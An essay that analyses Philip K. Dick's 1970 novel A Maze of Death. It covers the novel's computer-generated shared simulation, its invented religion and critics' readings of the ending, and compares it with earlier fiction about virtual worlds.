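# Philip K. Dick's A Maze of Death as an early shared-simulation story

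## The novel of 1970: what happens on Delmak-O and aboard the Persus 9

*A Maze of Death* is a science-fiction novel by the American writer Philip K. Dick. Fourteen colonists on the planet Delmak-O die, most of them violently, and then wake as the crew of a disabled starship, the Persus 9, whose computer generated the planet. Dick reveals this in the last two of the sixteen chapters. The book is an early story about a shared simulation, an artificial world that several people enter together through a machine and mistake for the real one.

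Dick (1928–1982) spent most of his life in California and wrote novels very quickly through the 1950s and 1960s. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction, in its entry *Dick, Philip K*, identifies one major theme in his work, the contrast between an objective reality and a world of appearances that somebody or something imposes on the characters. He wrote *A Maze of Death* in the autumn of 1968. In letters collected on the page *A mind-assaulting adventure in an unknown world*, he told an editor on 22 October that he had sent off the manuscript the day before, and called it a science-fiction mystery. Doubleday bought it within weeks and published it on 24 July 1970. According to Philip K. Dick Fans, a website on Dick's books, the manuscript was titled *The Hour of the T.E.N.C.H.*, while Dick's letters call the book *A Maze with Death*. The second title echoes chapter 8, where a colonist compares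 the group to rats in a maze with death.

### The colony

*A Maze of Death* (Dick, 1970) begins with two people who get what they prayed for. Ben Tallchief is a bored inventory clerk on a large ship. Seth Morley is a marine biologist who has spent eight years on a kibbutz, Tekel Upharsin, on a planet with no body of water. In their world, people transmit prayers by radio and sometimes receive help, as part of an invented religion that runs through the book. Both men get a transfer to Delmak-O, and Morley takes his wife Mary. They travel in "nosers", cheap craft too small to carry fuel for a return trip.

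None of the colonists on Delmak-O knows why the settlement exists. They include a linguist, a theologian, a sociologist and an expert in thermoplastics, and their only instruction is to wait for the last arrival and then have a satellite play them a recorded briefing. Glen Belsnor, the electronics man, starts the tape in chapter 4. A General Treaton greets the colony and begins to explain its purpose, but the recording breaks off mid-sentence because the playback head has jammed in recording mode and is wiping the tape. The satellite then sends back a signal that shuts down the settlement's transmitter, and the colonists, who have no way off the planet, are left without orders or a radio.

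Tallchief dies that evening, before he can compose a joint prayer for help, and Milton Babble, the doctor, blames an insect sting. During the night somebody crushes the skull of Susie Smart, the typist. The next day Betty Jo Berm, the linguist, drowns herself in a river. Tony Dunkelwelt, a teenager who has religious trances, mistakes the old custodian, Bert Kosler, for the religion's evil power and stabs him with a sword. Belsnor then shoots Tony. Roberta Rockingham, the elderly sociologist, disappears after a polite stranger in a leather uniform visits her. Ignatz Thugg, the thermoplastics man, gets Belsnor's pistol and kills Maggie Walsh, the theologian, as she walks towards him reading scripture aloud.

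Dick solves the first two murders late and almost in passing. In chapter 14, Babble admits that he killed Tallchief because he took him for a guard in disguise, and Mary Morley admits that she killed Susie over Seth. By then the focus has shifted from who killed whom to where they all are.

The planet has looked wrong from the start. In chapter 7 Morley puts a miniature building under a microscope and finds a stamp on its motor identifying it as from Terra (Earth). On an expedition the next day, Thugg pulls the head off a swimming creature, shows the others the wiring, and puts the head back on, and the creature swims away. The party then meets a river that Thugg does not remember from earlier trips. Wade Frazer, the psychologist, jokes that it is there for Morley, because he is a marine biologist. Maggie Walsh asks whether the landscape changes to suit what they expect, though no one present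 realises how good a question it is.

Beyond the river stands the Building, a huge, noisy, grey structure that seems to move about. In chapter 9, each colonist reads a different word over its entrance, and the word matches that colonist's craving. Morley, who loves food, sees a winery with a cheese-tasting room. Maggie Walsh sees "Wittery" and imagines a store of absolute knowledge. Frazer reads "Stoppery", a place that puts the incurably insane painlessly to death. Mary reads "Witchery", where she might learn to control her husband. Thugg reads "Hippery Hoppery", a sex show. Betty Jo Berm, who depends on pills, reads "Mekkisry", which she derives from an ancient word for power, and believes that she alone may not enter. She walks into the river while the others argue at the door. Because the signs differ, at least part of what each colonist perceives must come from that colonist's own mind,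 even though they agree on the wall, the smoke and the din.

The expedition also consults the tench, a huge cube of jelly. The colonists know that it makes poor copies of small objects, and that the copies rot within days. In chapter 10, Ned Russell, an economist who arrived late and unexpected, finds that it also answers questions written on paper. Its replies sound serious but resolve little. Dick says in his foreword that he took them from the *I Ching*, the Chinese book of divination.

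Two men in black leather now kill Belsnor and carry off Morley, who has a bullet wound in the shoulder. Morley kills them, flies their craft at random, and lands in a dead city that the craft's information system identifies as London. Delmak-O seems to be on Earth. Back at the settlement, Frazer concludes in chapter 14 that they are all criminally insane, that the Building is their prison and hospital, and that the authorities have let them out to test whether they can live together. Belsnor had guessed at something similar in chapter 10, when he wondered whether somebody had removed part of their memories.

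The theory is false, but it explains the missing memories, the violence, the Earth-made machinery, the London flight and the guards. It also fits the next discovery, that every colonist has a tattoo reading "Persus 9" and none can say where it came from. (Belsnor notices his own earlier, in a passage that spells the name "Perseus".) The colonists correctly conclude from what they can see that they have forgotten something and that the place is contrived, but the setting they now believe in is also imaginary.

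The five survivors ask the tench what Persus 9 is. It shudders, splits in two and then in four, and explodes, leaving the parts of an electronic computer among the jelly. The ground cracks open and the sky goes dark. Morley takes off alone. On his screen he sees the rest of the fourteen, including the dead, now old and frail, crossing a bridge to the Building as it flies apart. Then his craft crashes, and he dies in a rain of acid.

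### How fusion works

Chapter 15 opens with Belsnor, the captain of the Persus 9, taking a heavy cylinder off his aching head. Around him the others are sitting up in their cubicles, including everyone who died on Delmak-O, and Morley's shoulder has no wound. Their ship is circling a dead star. An accident has disabled the ship and its transmitter, and nobody expects ever to leave.

Dick calls the condition the crew have just left "polyencephalic fusion", a mock-technical phrase for many brains working as one. To begin the process, the crew meet to settle what kind of world they want. They then feed premises into the ship's computer, T.E.N.C.H. 889B, which works out what follows from them. For Delmak-O they supplied material on several major religions and the postulate that God exists, and the computer deduced a complete theology. They made up the planet's name by arranging random letters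 from the computer. Ben Tallchief says afterwards that he can hardly believe they invented anything so airtight, and Belsnor replies that the computer did most of it.

To enter, each of them lies down in a cubicle, plugs in a "life-protek" mechanism and lowers a wired cylinder over the head and shoulders. Their bodies and brains stay where they are, but their memory of the ship fades. Chapter 16 describes this from Mary Morley's point of view. She experiences darkness, then becomes unsure who she is, and then gradually forgets the ship and its sorrows until she is thinking only about the daylight to come.

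False memories replace the forgotten ones. Morley remembers eight years at Tekel Upharsin, including the quarrels and the bad cheese. After waking, he recognises these years as a "manufactured recall-datum" that the process planted in his mind to make the world feel authentic. Dick does not say exactly where the planted memories end and the experience begins. He narrates the Morleys' last day on the kibbutz as directly as the events on Delmak-O, and the book's final scene suggests that fusion may start on that day, the day of the transfer, and that everything earlier is planted memory.

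A world stays stable only if the whole crew projects it together. Otherwise it falls apart, as Delmak-O did near the end. The tench's fate also implies, though the novel never states it as a rule, that the world cannot survive a direct question about the ship. On waking, Morley says he now sees why the tench exploded, but he doesn't explain. The likeliest explanation is that the tench stood for the computer within the world the computer had created. A true answer would have reminded the crew of what they had to forget for Delmak-O to exist.

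Crew members who die in the simulation stay connected to it until the whole simulated world collapses. Morley thinks the ship's safety device, a "psychocircuitbreaker", should have disconnected everyone at the first murder, but it did not. The crew wake dazed and in need of drugs, and Morley always finds the change hardest.

Twelve days passed on the ship, while by Morley's reckoning the crew lived through little more than 24 hours, not counting the eight years of planted memories. His estimate is a little low, because two nights fall between his landing on Delmak-O and his death there. Ship time ran about twelve times as fast as simulated time by his estimate, and about six times as fast by the events Dick narrates. The crew want to pass the time, and Belsnor counts Delmak-O as a partial success because it got rid of almost two weeks. Another world, a warm sea called Aquasoma 3 in which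 they lived as dolphin-like mammals, lasted three months of ship time. They have had fifteen years of practice on a voyage that was meant to take twenty, and Tony Dunkelwelt, who is eighteen, has spent almost his whole life aboard.

Fusion was an ordinary amusement for long flights, an "escape toy", and after the accident the crew came to depend on it for their sanity. According to some published summaries, it also saves energy for the life-support system while the crew wait for rescue, but nothing in the novel supports this, and no one is waiting for rescue. The closest passage is in chapter 15, where Belsnor orders the standby heat turned up because Morley appears to be in shock.

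### Traces of the ship

The crew do not forget everything, and chapter 15 makes it possible to identify the memories that came through. The tattoo was the name of the ship. The tench had the same name as the ship's computer and turned out to have a computer inside it. The Building was the Boeing plant on the planet Proxima 10, where the company built the Persus 9 and the crew trained for sixteen months before departure. That explains why Morley's captors insisted in chapter 13 that he had seen the place before.

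Russell, the ship's military policeman, explains the men in black leather. He says that the thoughts of crew members who had already "died" were directing them, in an attempt to break up the world and start again. On his account, the guards were the victims themselves, still lying under their cylinders, rather than Earth's soldiers or hospital staff.

The crew do not comment on other parallels between the settlement and the ship. The settlement's transmitter fails, as the ship's already has, and neither the nosers nor the Persus 9 can go back. In chapter 14, Frazer claims to have had his tattoo since he was a baby, and Morley tells him, "You were never a baby." When challenged, Morley cannot properly explain the remark. He may just have lost his temper, but someone who half knew that Frazer's remembered childhood was fabricated might also blurt this out.

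The people who found these traces could not have learned of the ship from them, because the traces make sense only to someone who already remembers the Persus 9. The tattoo looked like the mark of a prisoner or of a military posting, and the Building looked like an asylum.

### Why the crew go back

Although Delmak-O was a horror, when Russell asks Morley in the galley afterwards whether he wishes he were there again, Morley says yes. Mary and Russell agree. Russell explains that on Delmak-O there was at least hope, whereas on the ship they can only grow old and die. Belsnor's crew also fear that they will lose their minds one by one, each leaving the rest more alone, and they rely largely on escape to stay sane.

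Babble and Frazer, the doctor and the psychologist, also defend the simulation on medical grounds. They argue that fourteen people shut up together have come to hate one another, and that simulated murder lets them release the hatred without harming anybody. Babble calls it "a total catharsis". Belsnor partly agrees because he feels less irritable, but he expects the irritability to return within a week or so. If he is right, the crew must keep repeating the treatment, and nothing aboard the ship removes the cause.

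In chapter 16, Morley comes to believe that the crew's hostility is growing and that each new world will be more savage than the last. Aquasoma 3, only eight months earlier, was peaceful and durable, and the crew have never before killed on the scale of Delmak-O. But Mary recalls that their first worlds were nightmares too, and she credits long practice with the improvement since. Hatred now seems to be reversing that improvement, though one bad episode is weak evidence that every later world will be worse. The prospect still frightens Morley enough that he puts his hand on a lever that would let out the ship's air. He does not pull it, and shortly afterwards he vanishes from the ship.

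Mary looks for Seth and cannot find him. Belsnor refuses to search until the crew have plotted their next world, and they enter it without her. She creeps back into the control cabin, where everyone else is lying under a cylinder and only her place and Seth's are empty. She cannot read the computer's settings, so she does not know what premises the others chose. She tells herself that the new world must be a reasonably good place, and lies down.

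The crew never decide in the text to return to Delmak-O, although Philip K. Dick Fans summarise the ending that way. When Mrs Rockingham begged never to see the planet again, Belsnor promised her, "We won't be going back to Delmak-O." Three of the crew had wished themselves there, which may hint at a return, and perhaps the others chose it after Mary left the meeting, but Dick does not say. If the rule about joint projection still holds, a world without Seth Morley should be less stable than the previous one.

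Mary opens her eyes at Tekel Upharsin. Fred Gossim, the kibbutz's chief engineer, who is not one of the crew, hands her a transfer to a colony. He first reads its name as "Delmar", and she corrects it to "Delmak-O". She has never heard of it and thinks it sounds highly interesting. She asks whether Seth got a transfer too, and Gossim asks who Seth is. Mary laughs, says she doesn't know, and goes off to pack.

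## The religion of Delmak-O and the appearance of the Intercessor

Seth Morley is missing from the last scene because the Intercessor, a god in the religion of Delmak-O, has taken him off the ship, or at least Morley believes so. The crew know that their own computer generated the Intercessor, so any reading of the ending has to start with what the colonists believe.

### Specktowsky's Book

The colonists' scripture is a cheap paperback, *How I Rose From the Dead in My Spare Time and So Can You*, by A. J. Specktowsky, a twenty-first-century Communist theologian. They call it the Book and consult it as an oracle. In chapter 6 Morley asks it who killed Ben Tallchief, opens it with his eyes shut and puts his finger on the words "the Form Destroyer". This frightens him, although the answer doesn't narrow the list of suspects, because the Form Destroyer causes every death in Specktowsky's system.

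Specktowsky teaches that God was the first and most natural thing to come into being, not a supernatural one. Creation spreads out from him in concentric circles, and his power, goodness and knowledge weaken with each wider circle. At the outermost circle he knew too little to notice that his act of creation had roused an adversary, the Form Destroyer, who brings age, decay and death into the world. Believers call this condition the Curse. Specktowsky cannot say whether the Form Destroyer came into being independently or is an aspect of God.

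God deals with people through three Manifestations. The Mentufacturer creates things, replaces them when they decay, and can turn back time. The Intercessor, who resembles Christ, lifted part of the Curse by sacrificing himself, and returned from death. The Walker-on-Earth visits people in human form, often without being called. Anyone who prays has to choose among them. When the transmitter fails in chapter 5, Maggie Walsh, the theologian, explains that the colonists should address the Mentufacturer if they want time rolled back to before they took the job, and the Intercessor if they want the Deity to stand in for them. Glen Belsnor, who would be satisfied with spare parts, drafts a one-line prayer to the Walker.

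The religion also has a history of the cosmos. A long struggle under the Curse came before the Intercessor, who first appeared about two thousand years before the colonists' time. The colonists live in the Specktowsky Period, when people can contact the Manifestations fairly easily. On the Day of Audit, which is still to come, every living creature, with the possible exception of the Form Destroyer, will return to the God from whom it came.

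Prayer in the novel works like radio. In chapter 1 Tallchief runs wires from his ship's transmitter to electrodes in his pineal gland, and a relay network carries his request around the galaxy until it reaches a "godworld", a planet whose inhabitants are so far above humans that people take them for the Deity. He has to wait for a free channel, and when he wants to send a thank-you, the radio operator says the equipment is busy all day. Fred Gossim, who runs the kibbutz, reads other people's prayers along with their other mail. Gravity weakens a prayer, so Morley proposes using the automatic pilot beam to carry one about ninety thousand miles out, then relying on the Deity to pick it up. Belsnor doesn't trust prayer without electronic help. When the satellite silences the settlement's radio, it therefore cuts the colonists off from their god as well as from Earth.

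### What the colonists have seen for themselves

Morley has better evidence for his faith than most believers, because the Walker appears to him in chapter 2. He has decided to take the first noser whose name begins with M, so he picks the *Morbid Chicken* and spends the day loading it. At dusk the Walker comes up to him in a loose robe, tells him the craft will never reach Delmak-O, and helps him move his boxes to a sound one. It says it is proud of him and reminds him of a greedy tomcat he once owned, which died after stealing scraps from a garbage pail. Morley would have wanted the cat back exactly as it was, greed included. The Walker twice asks whether he has ever thought of getting psychiatric help. He says no both times, but it still blesses him and promises that he will see the cat again in Paradise.

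Two chapters later, Morley embellishes the story when he tells it to the other colonists. His Walker now praises his compassion for lower life forms and predicts that he will save lives, physically and spiritually. Neither remark appears in Dick's account of the meeting. In the world of Delmak-O, something did visit Morley, but he adds to the story within a few days. That is a reason for caution later, when he is the only witness to the Intercessor.

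Milton Babble, the doctor, argues against the religion in chapter 7. He earlier boasted of ten meetings with the Deity, but now explains that he meant ordinary people who behaved as the Walker would. Babble argues that a stranger gave Morley sensible advice, and that Morley saw the Walker because his upbringing had taught him to expect it. He accepts that the beings on the godworlds are real, but says they evolved as humans did and that we have only their word that they created the universe. He adds that Europeans told the peoples of the Americas much the same thing. Morley objects that the colonists had a motive to lie, whereas these beings are saintly and grant prayers, such as Tallchief's. Babble asks whether they sent Tallchief to Delmak-O to die, and Morley can answer only that the Deity does not know everything. Specktowsky does teach this, but it also means that no answered prayer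 could count against the doctrine, however badly it turns out.

Tony Dunkelwelt, the teenager who has trances, thinks Specktowsky's theology is incomplete. He claims to see a God above God who includes the Form Destroyer along with the three Manifestations. He argues that the Form Destroyer is absolutely not God, that being absolutely not God is a category of being, and that God contains every category of being, so God can be absolutely not God. Tony admits that this conclusion defies logic, but he presents that as a sign of its depth. Susie Smart asks how he can call something real when nobody else can see it. By the next afternoon he has killed Bert Kosler, acting on another private vision.

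The doctrine that matters most to the plot concerns perception. In chapter 8, Maggie Walsh quotes Specktowsky's teaching that people under the Curse are "prisoners of our own preconceptions and expectations", stuck in a partial reality until the Intercessor releases them. Wade Frazer, the psychologist, replies that nobody ever sees reality as it is, and cites Kant. Shortly afterwards, at Ned Russell's suggestion, Maggie prays for the veil of illusion to rise, and the real Building appears a hundred yards away. Her creed is more accurate than she can know, since the colonists are living in a world they made from their own premises and then forgot making. But Specktowsky blames a cosmic adversary for an illusion that the colonists created themselves to pass the time.

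### Where the religion comes from

In the foreword, Dick says that the theology is not an analog of any known religion. He and William Sarill developed it as an abstract logical system from the "arbitrary postulate that God exists". Dick also learned new theological material from conversations with James A. Pike, an Episcopal bishop who died before the book appeared.

He also credits Richard Wagner's opera cycle *Der Ring des Nibelungen* for everything about Wotan, the chief of the gods, and about the gods' destruction. In chapter 10, as Betty Jo Berm's body drifts away on a burning raft, Morley suddenly sees the river as the Rhine, the Building as the gods' castle Valhalla, and the tench as Erda, the earth goddess who answers Wotan's questions. Wotan wanders among mortals with one eye, so Morley asks Russell about his sight, and Russell admits that one of his eyes is false. The parallels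 are startlingly close, but nothing comes of them, and Morley notes that Specktowsky mentions none of them.

The tench, whose replies come from the *I Ching*, gives the closest thing to a ruling on theology when Maggie Walsh asks it whether there is a God. It answers, "You would not believe me." Russell points out that this is correct. Neither a yes nor a no could change her mind, because she already believes the yes and would reject the no.

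In Chapter 15, T.E.N.C.H. 889B starts from the same postulate as Dick and Sarill, which puts Dick's account of his own method into the story. The computer also turns the crew's dead captain into the prophet Specktowsky, so the author of *How I Rose From the Dead* is a dead man brought back as a character. But the crew also supplied material from several existing religions, which fits poorly with the foreword's claim that Dick and Sarill started from an abstract postulate.

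Eugene Warren, who taught humanities at the University of Missouri at Rolla, did not accept that claim. In a 1977 piece for *Refiner's Fire*, an arts column in the evangelical magazine *Christianity Today*, he called the religion a composite of real ones "with a definite gnostic tinge". He matched the Mentufacturer to God the Father, the Intercessor to Christ and the Walker to the Holy Spirit, and counted five periods of cosmic history that follow the Bible's, including a covenant with the Jews. Gnosticism is a modern name for a group of religious movements from the first centuries AD. Many gnostics taught that a series of lesser powers flowed from a remote, perfect God, that an ignorant or hostile one of these made the material world, and that secret knowledge could free people from it.

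Warren cites the series of weakening circles as evidence of the gnostic tinge, and the idea of the world as a deception also supports him. But Specktowsky's creator is good, and the Form Destroyer spoils a world he did not make, which is closer to ordinary Christian teaching than to the gnostic picture of a botched or malicious creation. Still, the parallels are close enough to contradict Dick's statement that the religion is "not an analog of any known religion", unless he meant only that no single religion matches the whole.

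Warren also doubts that Dick offered the theology as true, whereas C. S. Lewis believed the theology behind his own invented worlds. Warren thinks Dick imagined people who believe the theology and therefore experience it as real. Dick was similarly tentative in the private notes on religion he wrote after 1974. Gabriel McKee, in *Philip K. Dick*, describes the theology in these notes as speculative, a series of proposals with no final assertion.

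After Ignatz Thugg shoots Maggie Walsh, the novel follows her consciousness through an experience that, according to Dick's foreword, reproduces an LSD experience of his own "in exact detail". Glenn (2018), in *New Wave Sci-Fi 75 (29)*, calls it Dick's only LSD trip. Maggie has not actually died and is still connected to the computer, so her vision shows what dying feels like in the simulated world but is no evidence of an afterlife outside it. Lawrence Sutin's 1989 biography, quoted in Biblioklept's *On Philip K. Dick's novel A Maze of Death*, says that the colonists learn the truth of Milton's maxim that the mind creates its own heavens and hells. The maxim fits Maggie's death well but Seth Morley's departure less well, because he is awake at the time and his body goes too.

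### The Intercessor aboard the ship

After the crew wake, Morley says that he wishes there really were an Intercessor. In chapter 16, he is alone in another part of the ship, with his hand on the lever that would let out the air and kill everyone, when the Intercessor comes to him. Morley protests that the crew invented him. The Intercessor doesn't argue, and asks where Morley would like to go and what he would like to be. He says that this will not be another illusion, because Morley will die and be reborn, but that Morley may decide only for himself. Morley asks to be a cactus on some warm world where nobody will bother him, asleep but still aware of the sun and of himself. He wants rest but not oblivion, so Warren is mistaken in reporting that he chooses to be alive but not conscious. Morley takes the Intercessor's hand, feels happier than he has ever been, and goes with him.

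One explanation is that Morley is hallucinating. He has only recently come out of fusion, he has just wished for the Intercessor to come, and he is close to suicide. Babble's objection from chapter 7, that Morley sees what he expects to see, applies even more strongly here. Warren argues that Delmak-O is as real as the ship because the whole crew experienced it, quoting Dick's remark from *Rolling Stone* that when two people dream the same dream, it stops being an illusion. The Intercessor fails this test because only Morley sees him.

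A hallucination cannot remove a man from a sealed ship, however. Mary looks for her husband, Morley, and cannot find him, and the hatches are closed, so he has not walked out into space. Dick warns in the foreword that the reader sees reality only through one character's mind at a time, but the search is told from Mary's point of view, so a second mind confirms that Morley has gone. This evidence is weak because Belsnor refuses to organise a search, which leaves only Mary's word and an empty cubicle. Morley could be lying dead or unconscious somewhere she missed. Dick doesn't hint at this, but nothing he writes rules it out.

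In the last scene, at Tekel Upharsin, Mary has forgotten Seth Morley and Gossim has never heard of him. Fusion always replaces the crew's memories, and Seth did not enter the new world, so it has no place for him. Mary still knew she had a husband minutes earlier on the ship, so the scene is weaker evidence than it seems that somebody erased him from existence.

Perhaps the Persus 9 is itself a constructed world. Warren comes close to suggesting this when he says that the artificial memories cast doubt on the "real" ones. The crew have no more reason to trust their memories of the voyage than Morley had to trust his memories of eight years on the kibbutz. A god might well appear in a world that a computer was running. There is a precedent on Delmak-O, where a stranger with an almost radiant face calls on Roberta Rockingham before she disappears, and she wonders whether he is a Manifestation.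 He tells her that he has come to fly her home, and she later wakes aboard the ship. If Morley's disappearance works in the same way, he should wake in a world outside the ship.

Dick never shows a world beyond the ship, and the comparison with Delmak-O goes no further. On Delmak-O, the tattoo, the tench and the Building were all clues to something the crew had forgotten. The ship contains no such clues to a world outside it. Only the Intercessor is out of place there, and he comes from the world the crew have just left. The ship also carries on as before without Morley, although a world that needed the whole crew to project it should be disturbed when one of them goes. The ship may still be a construct, as any place in the book may be, but almost the only evidence for this is the Intercessor's appearance, which the idea is meant to explain.

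The remaining possibility is that the Intercessor is who he says he is. This accounts for both the visitor and the missing man, and it agrees with what the colonists believed about him, including that he frees people from a false reality. Babble would answer that the only evidence of divinity is, again, the god's own word. A harder problem is the coincidence that a computer made up a saviour for a game and he turned out to exist. The novel's premises make this a little less strange. T.E.N.C.H. 889B drew conclusions from the postulate that God exists, rather than writing fiction in the ordinary sense. If the postulate is true in the universe of the Persus 9, and the deductions were sound, the computer could have arrived at a true theology while the crew thought they were playing. Nobody in the book proposes this. Of the three explanations, this one relies least on events that Dick leaves out,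 but the reader has to accept more at the start than with the other two.

Warren leaves open whether the Intercessor is a remnant of the hallucination or real, since nobody can find Morley, and this is fair to the text. His claim that no clear revelation ever enters the world of Dick's characters is less convincing, because the Intercessor's visit, even if it is a delusion, is very clear to Morley.

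### What critics make of the ending

Critics disagree about whether these last turns save the novel or expose its faults. In *P.K. Dick's Opus* (1975), the literary scholar Darko Suvin, who edited an early collection of academic work on Dick, judged the fiction from 1966 onwards to be "in many ways a falling off". Forty years later, in *Goodbye and Hello* (2015), he classed *A Maze of Death* with *Our Friends from Frolix 8* and *Flow My Tears, the Policeman Said* as "broken-backed narratives". He distinguishes between stories that question how people know reality and stories that question reality itself. In his view, most of this novel is a banal version of the second kind, with too little control over a plot of successive murders like that of Agatha Christie's *And Then There Were None*. The discovery of the ship then returns it to the first kind in the final dozen pages. He gives the Intercessor's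 arrival half a sentence, treating it as another of Dick's habitual last-minute reversals.

Warren also grants that the discovery of the ship might leave readers feeling tricked. He says it doesn't, because Morley has become real enough for them to go on caring about him and because Dick then adds further twists that cast doubt on the ship as well. The Encyclopedia of Science Fiction rates the book even more highly. It describes the book as "a bleak, poisoned exercise in theology", reports that some consider it Dick's finest work, and ranks it and *Ubik* as his last two "untroubled" works of genius.

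Suvin and Warren disagree partly because they look for different things in Dick. Suvin reads him for what he can tell readers about society, and regards the theology of the later novels as largely a product of the author's private psychology. Warren chose this novel because its theology is explicit. Suvin has the better case on the murders, since Dick settles two of them in passing after the reader has stopped wondering about them. The charge is harder to sustain against the Intercessor, because prayers, visitations and arguments about God run through the book from its first page and give the reader some reason to expect the god to appear.

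Christopher Palmer, who wrote a 2003 book on Dick, raises a different worry about such gods. In a passage that Agranoff (2026) quotes, he finds Dick torn between a high regard for individuality and a sense that ordinary people need help from a superior being, who may swallow them up while helping them. Palmer's *Postmodernism and the Birth of the Author in Philip K. Dick's Valis* (1991) argues that deities in Dick's fiction, kindly and evil alike, threaten people by absorbing them into a unity. Agranoff names *A Maze of Death* as one of the strongest examples of this fear of being consumed.

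The Day of Audit, when all creatures go back into one God, fits that description, but Morley's rescue does not. The Walker admired him for wanting his cat back with all its faults, and the Intercessor asks him what he would like to be and lets him remain aware of himself. The harmful merging of minds in this novel is polyencephalic fusion, which the crew enter by choice. Morley escapes it by becoming a plant that nobody will bother.

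## The book's place in fiction about virtual worlds, from 1930 to the present

Readers today would describe polyencephalic fusion as virtual reality, but that phrase came into use more than ten years after Dick wrote the novel. The SF Encyclopedia's *Virtual Reality* entry says that people usually credit the computer pioneer Jaron Lanier with coining it, probably around 1981. The earliest use in science fiction that its editors can trace is in Damien Broderick's *The Judas Mandala* (1982). The entry defines a virtual reality, in ordinary usage, as a computer-generated scenario that seems real to the people who enter it and that they can act upon.

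The idea of a virtual world is much older than the name, and how early *A Maze of Death* looks depends on which of its features one counts. In the novel, a computer makes the world of Delmak-O, and several people share it. They helped to design it, they have forgotten the world outside, and their bodies are elsewhere. Earlier writers had used each of these features, though rarely all at once.

### Silver wires, sagas and simulators

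Laurence Manning and Fletcher Pratt published "The City of the Living Dead" in May 1930. The people in their city lie encased in silver wires, which feed them artificial sensations and meet their physical needs. As in Dick's novel forty years later, they seem to be somewhere other than where their bodies are, but the story predates electronic computers, and each sleeper appears to dream alone. SF Encyclopedia goes back further, to E. M. Forster's "The Machine Stops" (1909), whose characters live in isolated cells and get all their entertainment from a global network.

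Arthur C. Clarke came much closer in *The City and the Stars* (1956). The inhabitants of Diaspar, a sealed city in the far future, amuse themselves with artificial adventures called sagas. Friends can enter a saga together and change what happens in it, and while it lasts they cannot tell it from reality. Clarke wonders in passing whether Diaspar itself might be the dream. He opens the novel inside a saga, with a young man named Alvin and his friends lost underground, and lets the reader believe the caves are real. The adventure breaks down when Alvin insists on finding a way to the outside, which nobody else in Diaspar would want to do. Delmak-O likewise breaks down when the colonists ask the tench about the Persus 9, which lies outside their simulation.

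The sagas therefore share most of fusion's features. Machines produce them, several people share them, and the players seem to forget for a while that they are playing. But artists composed the sagas long ago, so the players explore a world they had no part in designing. They also forget much less than Dick's crew do. Alvin keeps his name, his friends and his awkward temperament, whereas Seth Morley acquires false memories of eight years on a kibbutz.

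Daniel F. Galouye's *Simulacron-3* (1964), known in Britain as *Counterfeit World*, runs its simulated world on a computer. Yoke (2019), in *Counterfeit World by Daniel F. Galouye*, explains that a polling company has built an electronic population to test public opinion without surveying real people. Doug Hall, the company's new director, notices people and things disappearing and works out that his own world is also a simulation. Jinx, the woman he loves, comes from the world outside it and tells him that he is an electronic copy of the man who operates his world.

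Hall and his neighbours are simulated minds, which exist only as part of a computer's running program and have never had an outside life. Jinx is an outside participant, someone whose brain is outside the simulation and connected to it, and she remembers where she came from. The largest difference between the two novels is that all fourteen people on Delmak-O are outside participants like Jinx, though they don't know it. When Hall learns the truth, he has no body to wake up in, and he gets out only because Jinx swaps him with the operator just before he dies.

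In Galouye's novel, an inhabitant of the company's simulator also escapes, coming up through the hookup and taking over an assistant's body. Dick's Intercessor may likewise pass from a computer's world into the one above it, but Dick, unlike Galouye, doesn't explain how.

Babble defends fusion on medical grounds, arguing that simulated murder drains off real hatred. This idea also had precedents. In Ben Bova's *The Dueling Machine*, a 1963 story that Bova expanded into a novel in 1969, enemies settle disputes without bloodshed by fighting in an imaginary world. In Brian Ball's *Sundog* (1965), the inhabitants of a military dictatorship have a similar outlet called "totex", for total experience.

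### Dick's own earlier versions

In a letter reproduced by Philip K. Dick Fans, Dick tells the editor Don Wollheim about the finished manuscript and asks whether his next novel should avoid any theme, "such as reality-versus-illusion, for example". He had already written several books on that theme.

In *Eye in the Sky* (1957), an accident at a particle accelerator knocks eight people unconscious, and together they pass through a series of worlds, each formed from the beliefs and fears of one member of the group. The first belongs to Arthur Sylvester, an elderly believer in an obscure sect, and in it prayers and curses work. Reviews from My Couch's *Paranoia reigns in PKD’s ‘A Maze of Death’ (1970)* connects the two novels through their effective prayers and subjective points of view, and calls the later one less successful. But prayers work in Sylvester's world because he believes in them,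 whereas in *A Maze of Death* they work because the crew of the Persus 9 gave a computer the premise that God exists. Another difference is that the eight remember the accident. Once they realise whose mind they are in, they can escape by knocking that person out, though the next world is usually just as bad.

*The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch* (1965) comes closer still. Colonists in miserable burrows on Mars chew a drug called Can-D, which carries them into the miniature world of a doll, Perky Pat, and her boyfriend Walt. The women present all become Pat together, and the men become Walt. The colonists buy and arrange the tiny furniture, so they help design the place. One of them, Sam Regan, arrives not knowing who he is, then finds a note in his own handwriting saying that this is an illusion and that he lives on Mars. Five years before *A Maze of Death*, Dick had imagined unhappy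 people escaping together into a world they had furnished and partly forgetting the real one, though they used a drug instead of a computer. Users of a rival drug in the novel, Chew-Z, can never be certain that they have come back, and *A Maze of Death* raises the same doubt about whether life aboard the Persus 9 is real.

In *Ubik* (1969), a team of specialists believe they have survived a bomb on the Moon. They are actually in cold storage in "half-life", a state in which the dead keep some consciousness for a time. Another of the dead, a boy named Jory, is consuming them and creating their surroundings. Fantasy Literature's *A Maze of Death by Philip K. Dick* notes that the two plots are similar, since in both an unknown killer picks off a trapped group one by one. Like the colonists in *A Maze of Death*, the victims in *Ubik* are wrong about where they are. But they did not choose their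 world, no computer runs it, and they cannot wake up.

### What was new in 1970

Set side by side, the seven works answer the five questions as follows.

| Work | Made by a computer? | Shared? | Outside forgotten? | Designed by those inside? | Bodies elsewhere? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "The City of the Living Dead" (1930) | By machines, before computers | Apparently not | Unclear | Apparently not | Yes |
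| *The City and the Stars* (1956) | By machines, from artists' designs | Yes | Apparently, while a saga lasts | No | Yes |
| *Eye in the Sky* (1957) | No, by one person's mind | Yes | No | By one of them, unawares | Yes |
| *Simulacron-3* (1964) | Yes | Yes | Most never knew it | No | Only for visitors |
| *The Three Stigmata of Palmer Eldritch* (1965) | No, by a drug | Yes, with Can-D | Partly | Partly | Yes |
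| *Ubik* (1969) | No, by one person's mind | Yes | They don't know they have died | No | Yes |
| *A Maze of Death* (1970) | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Of the seven works compared, only *A Maze of Death* has a clear yes in every column. This suggests that Dick combined features that had appeared separately in the earlier stories, but not that his book was the first of its kind. Clarke's story lacks little except design by the players, and Can-D provides almost everything except the computer. A forgotten magazine story outside this comparison could also have every feature.

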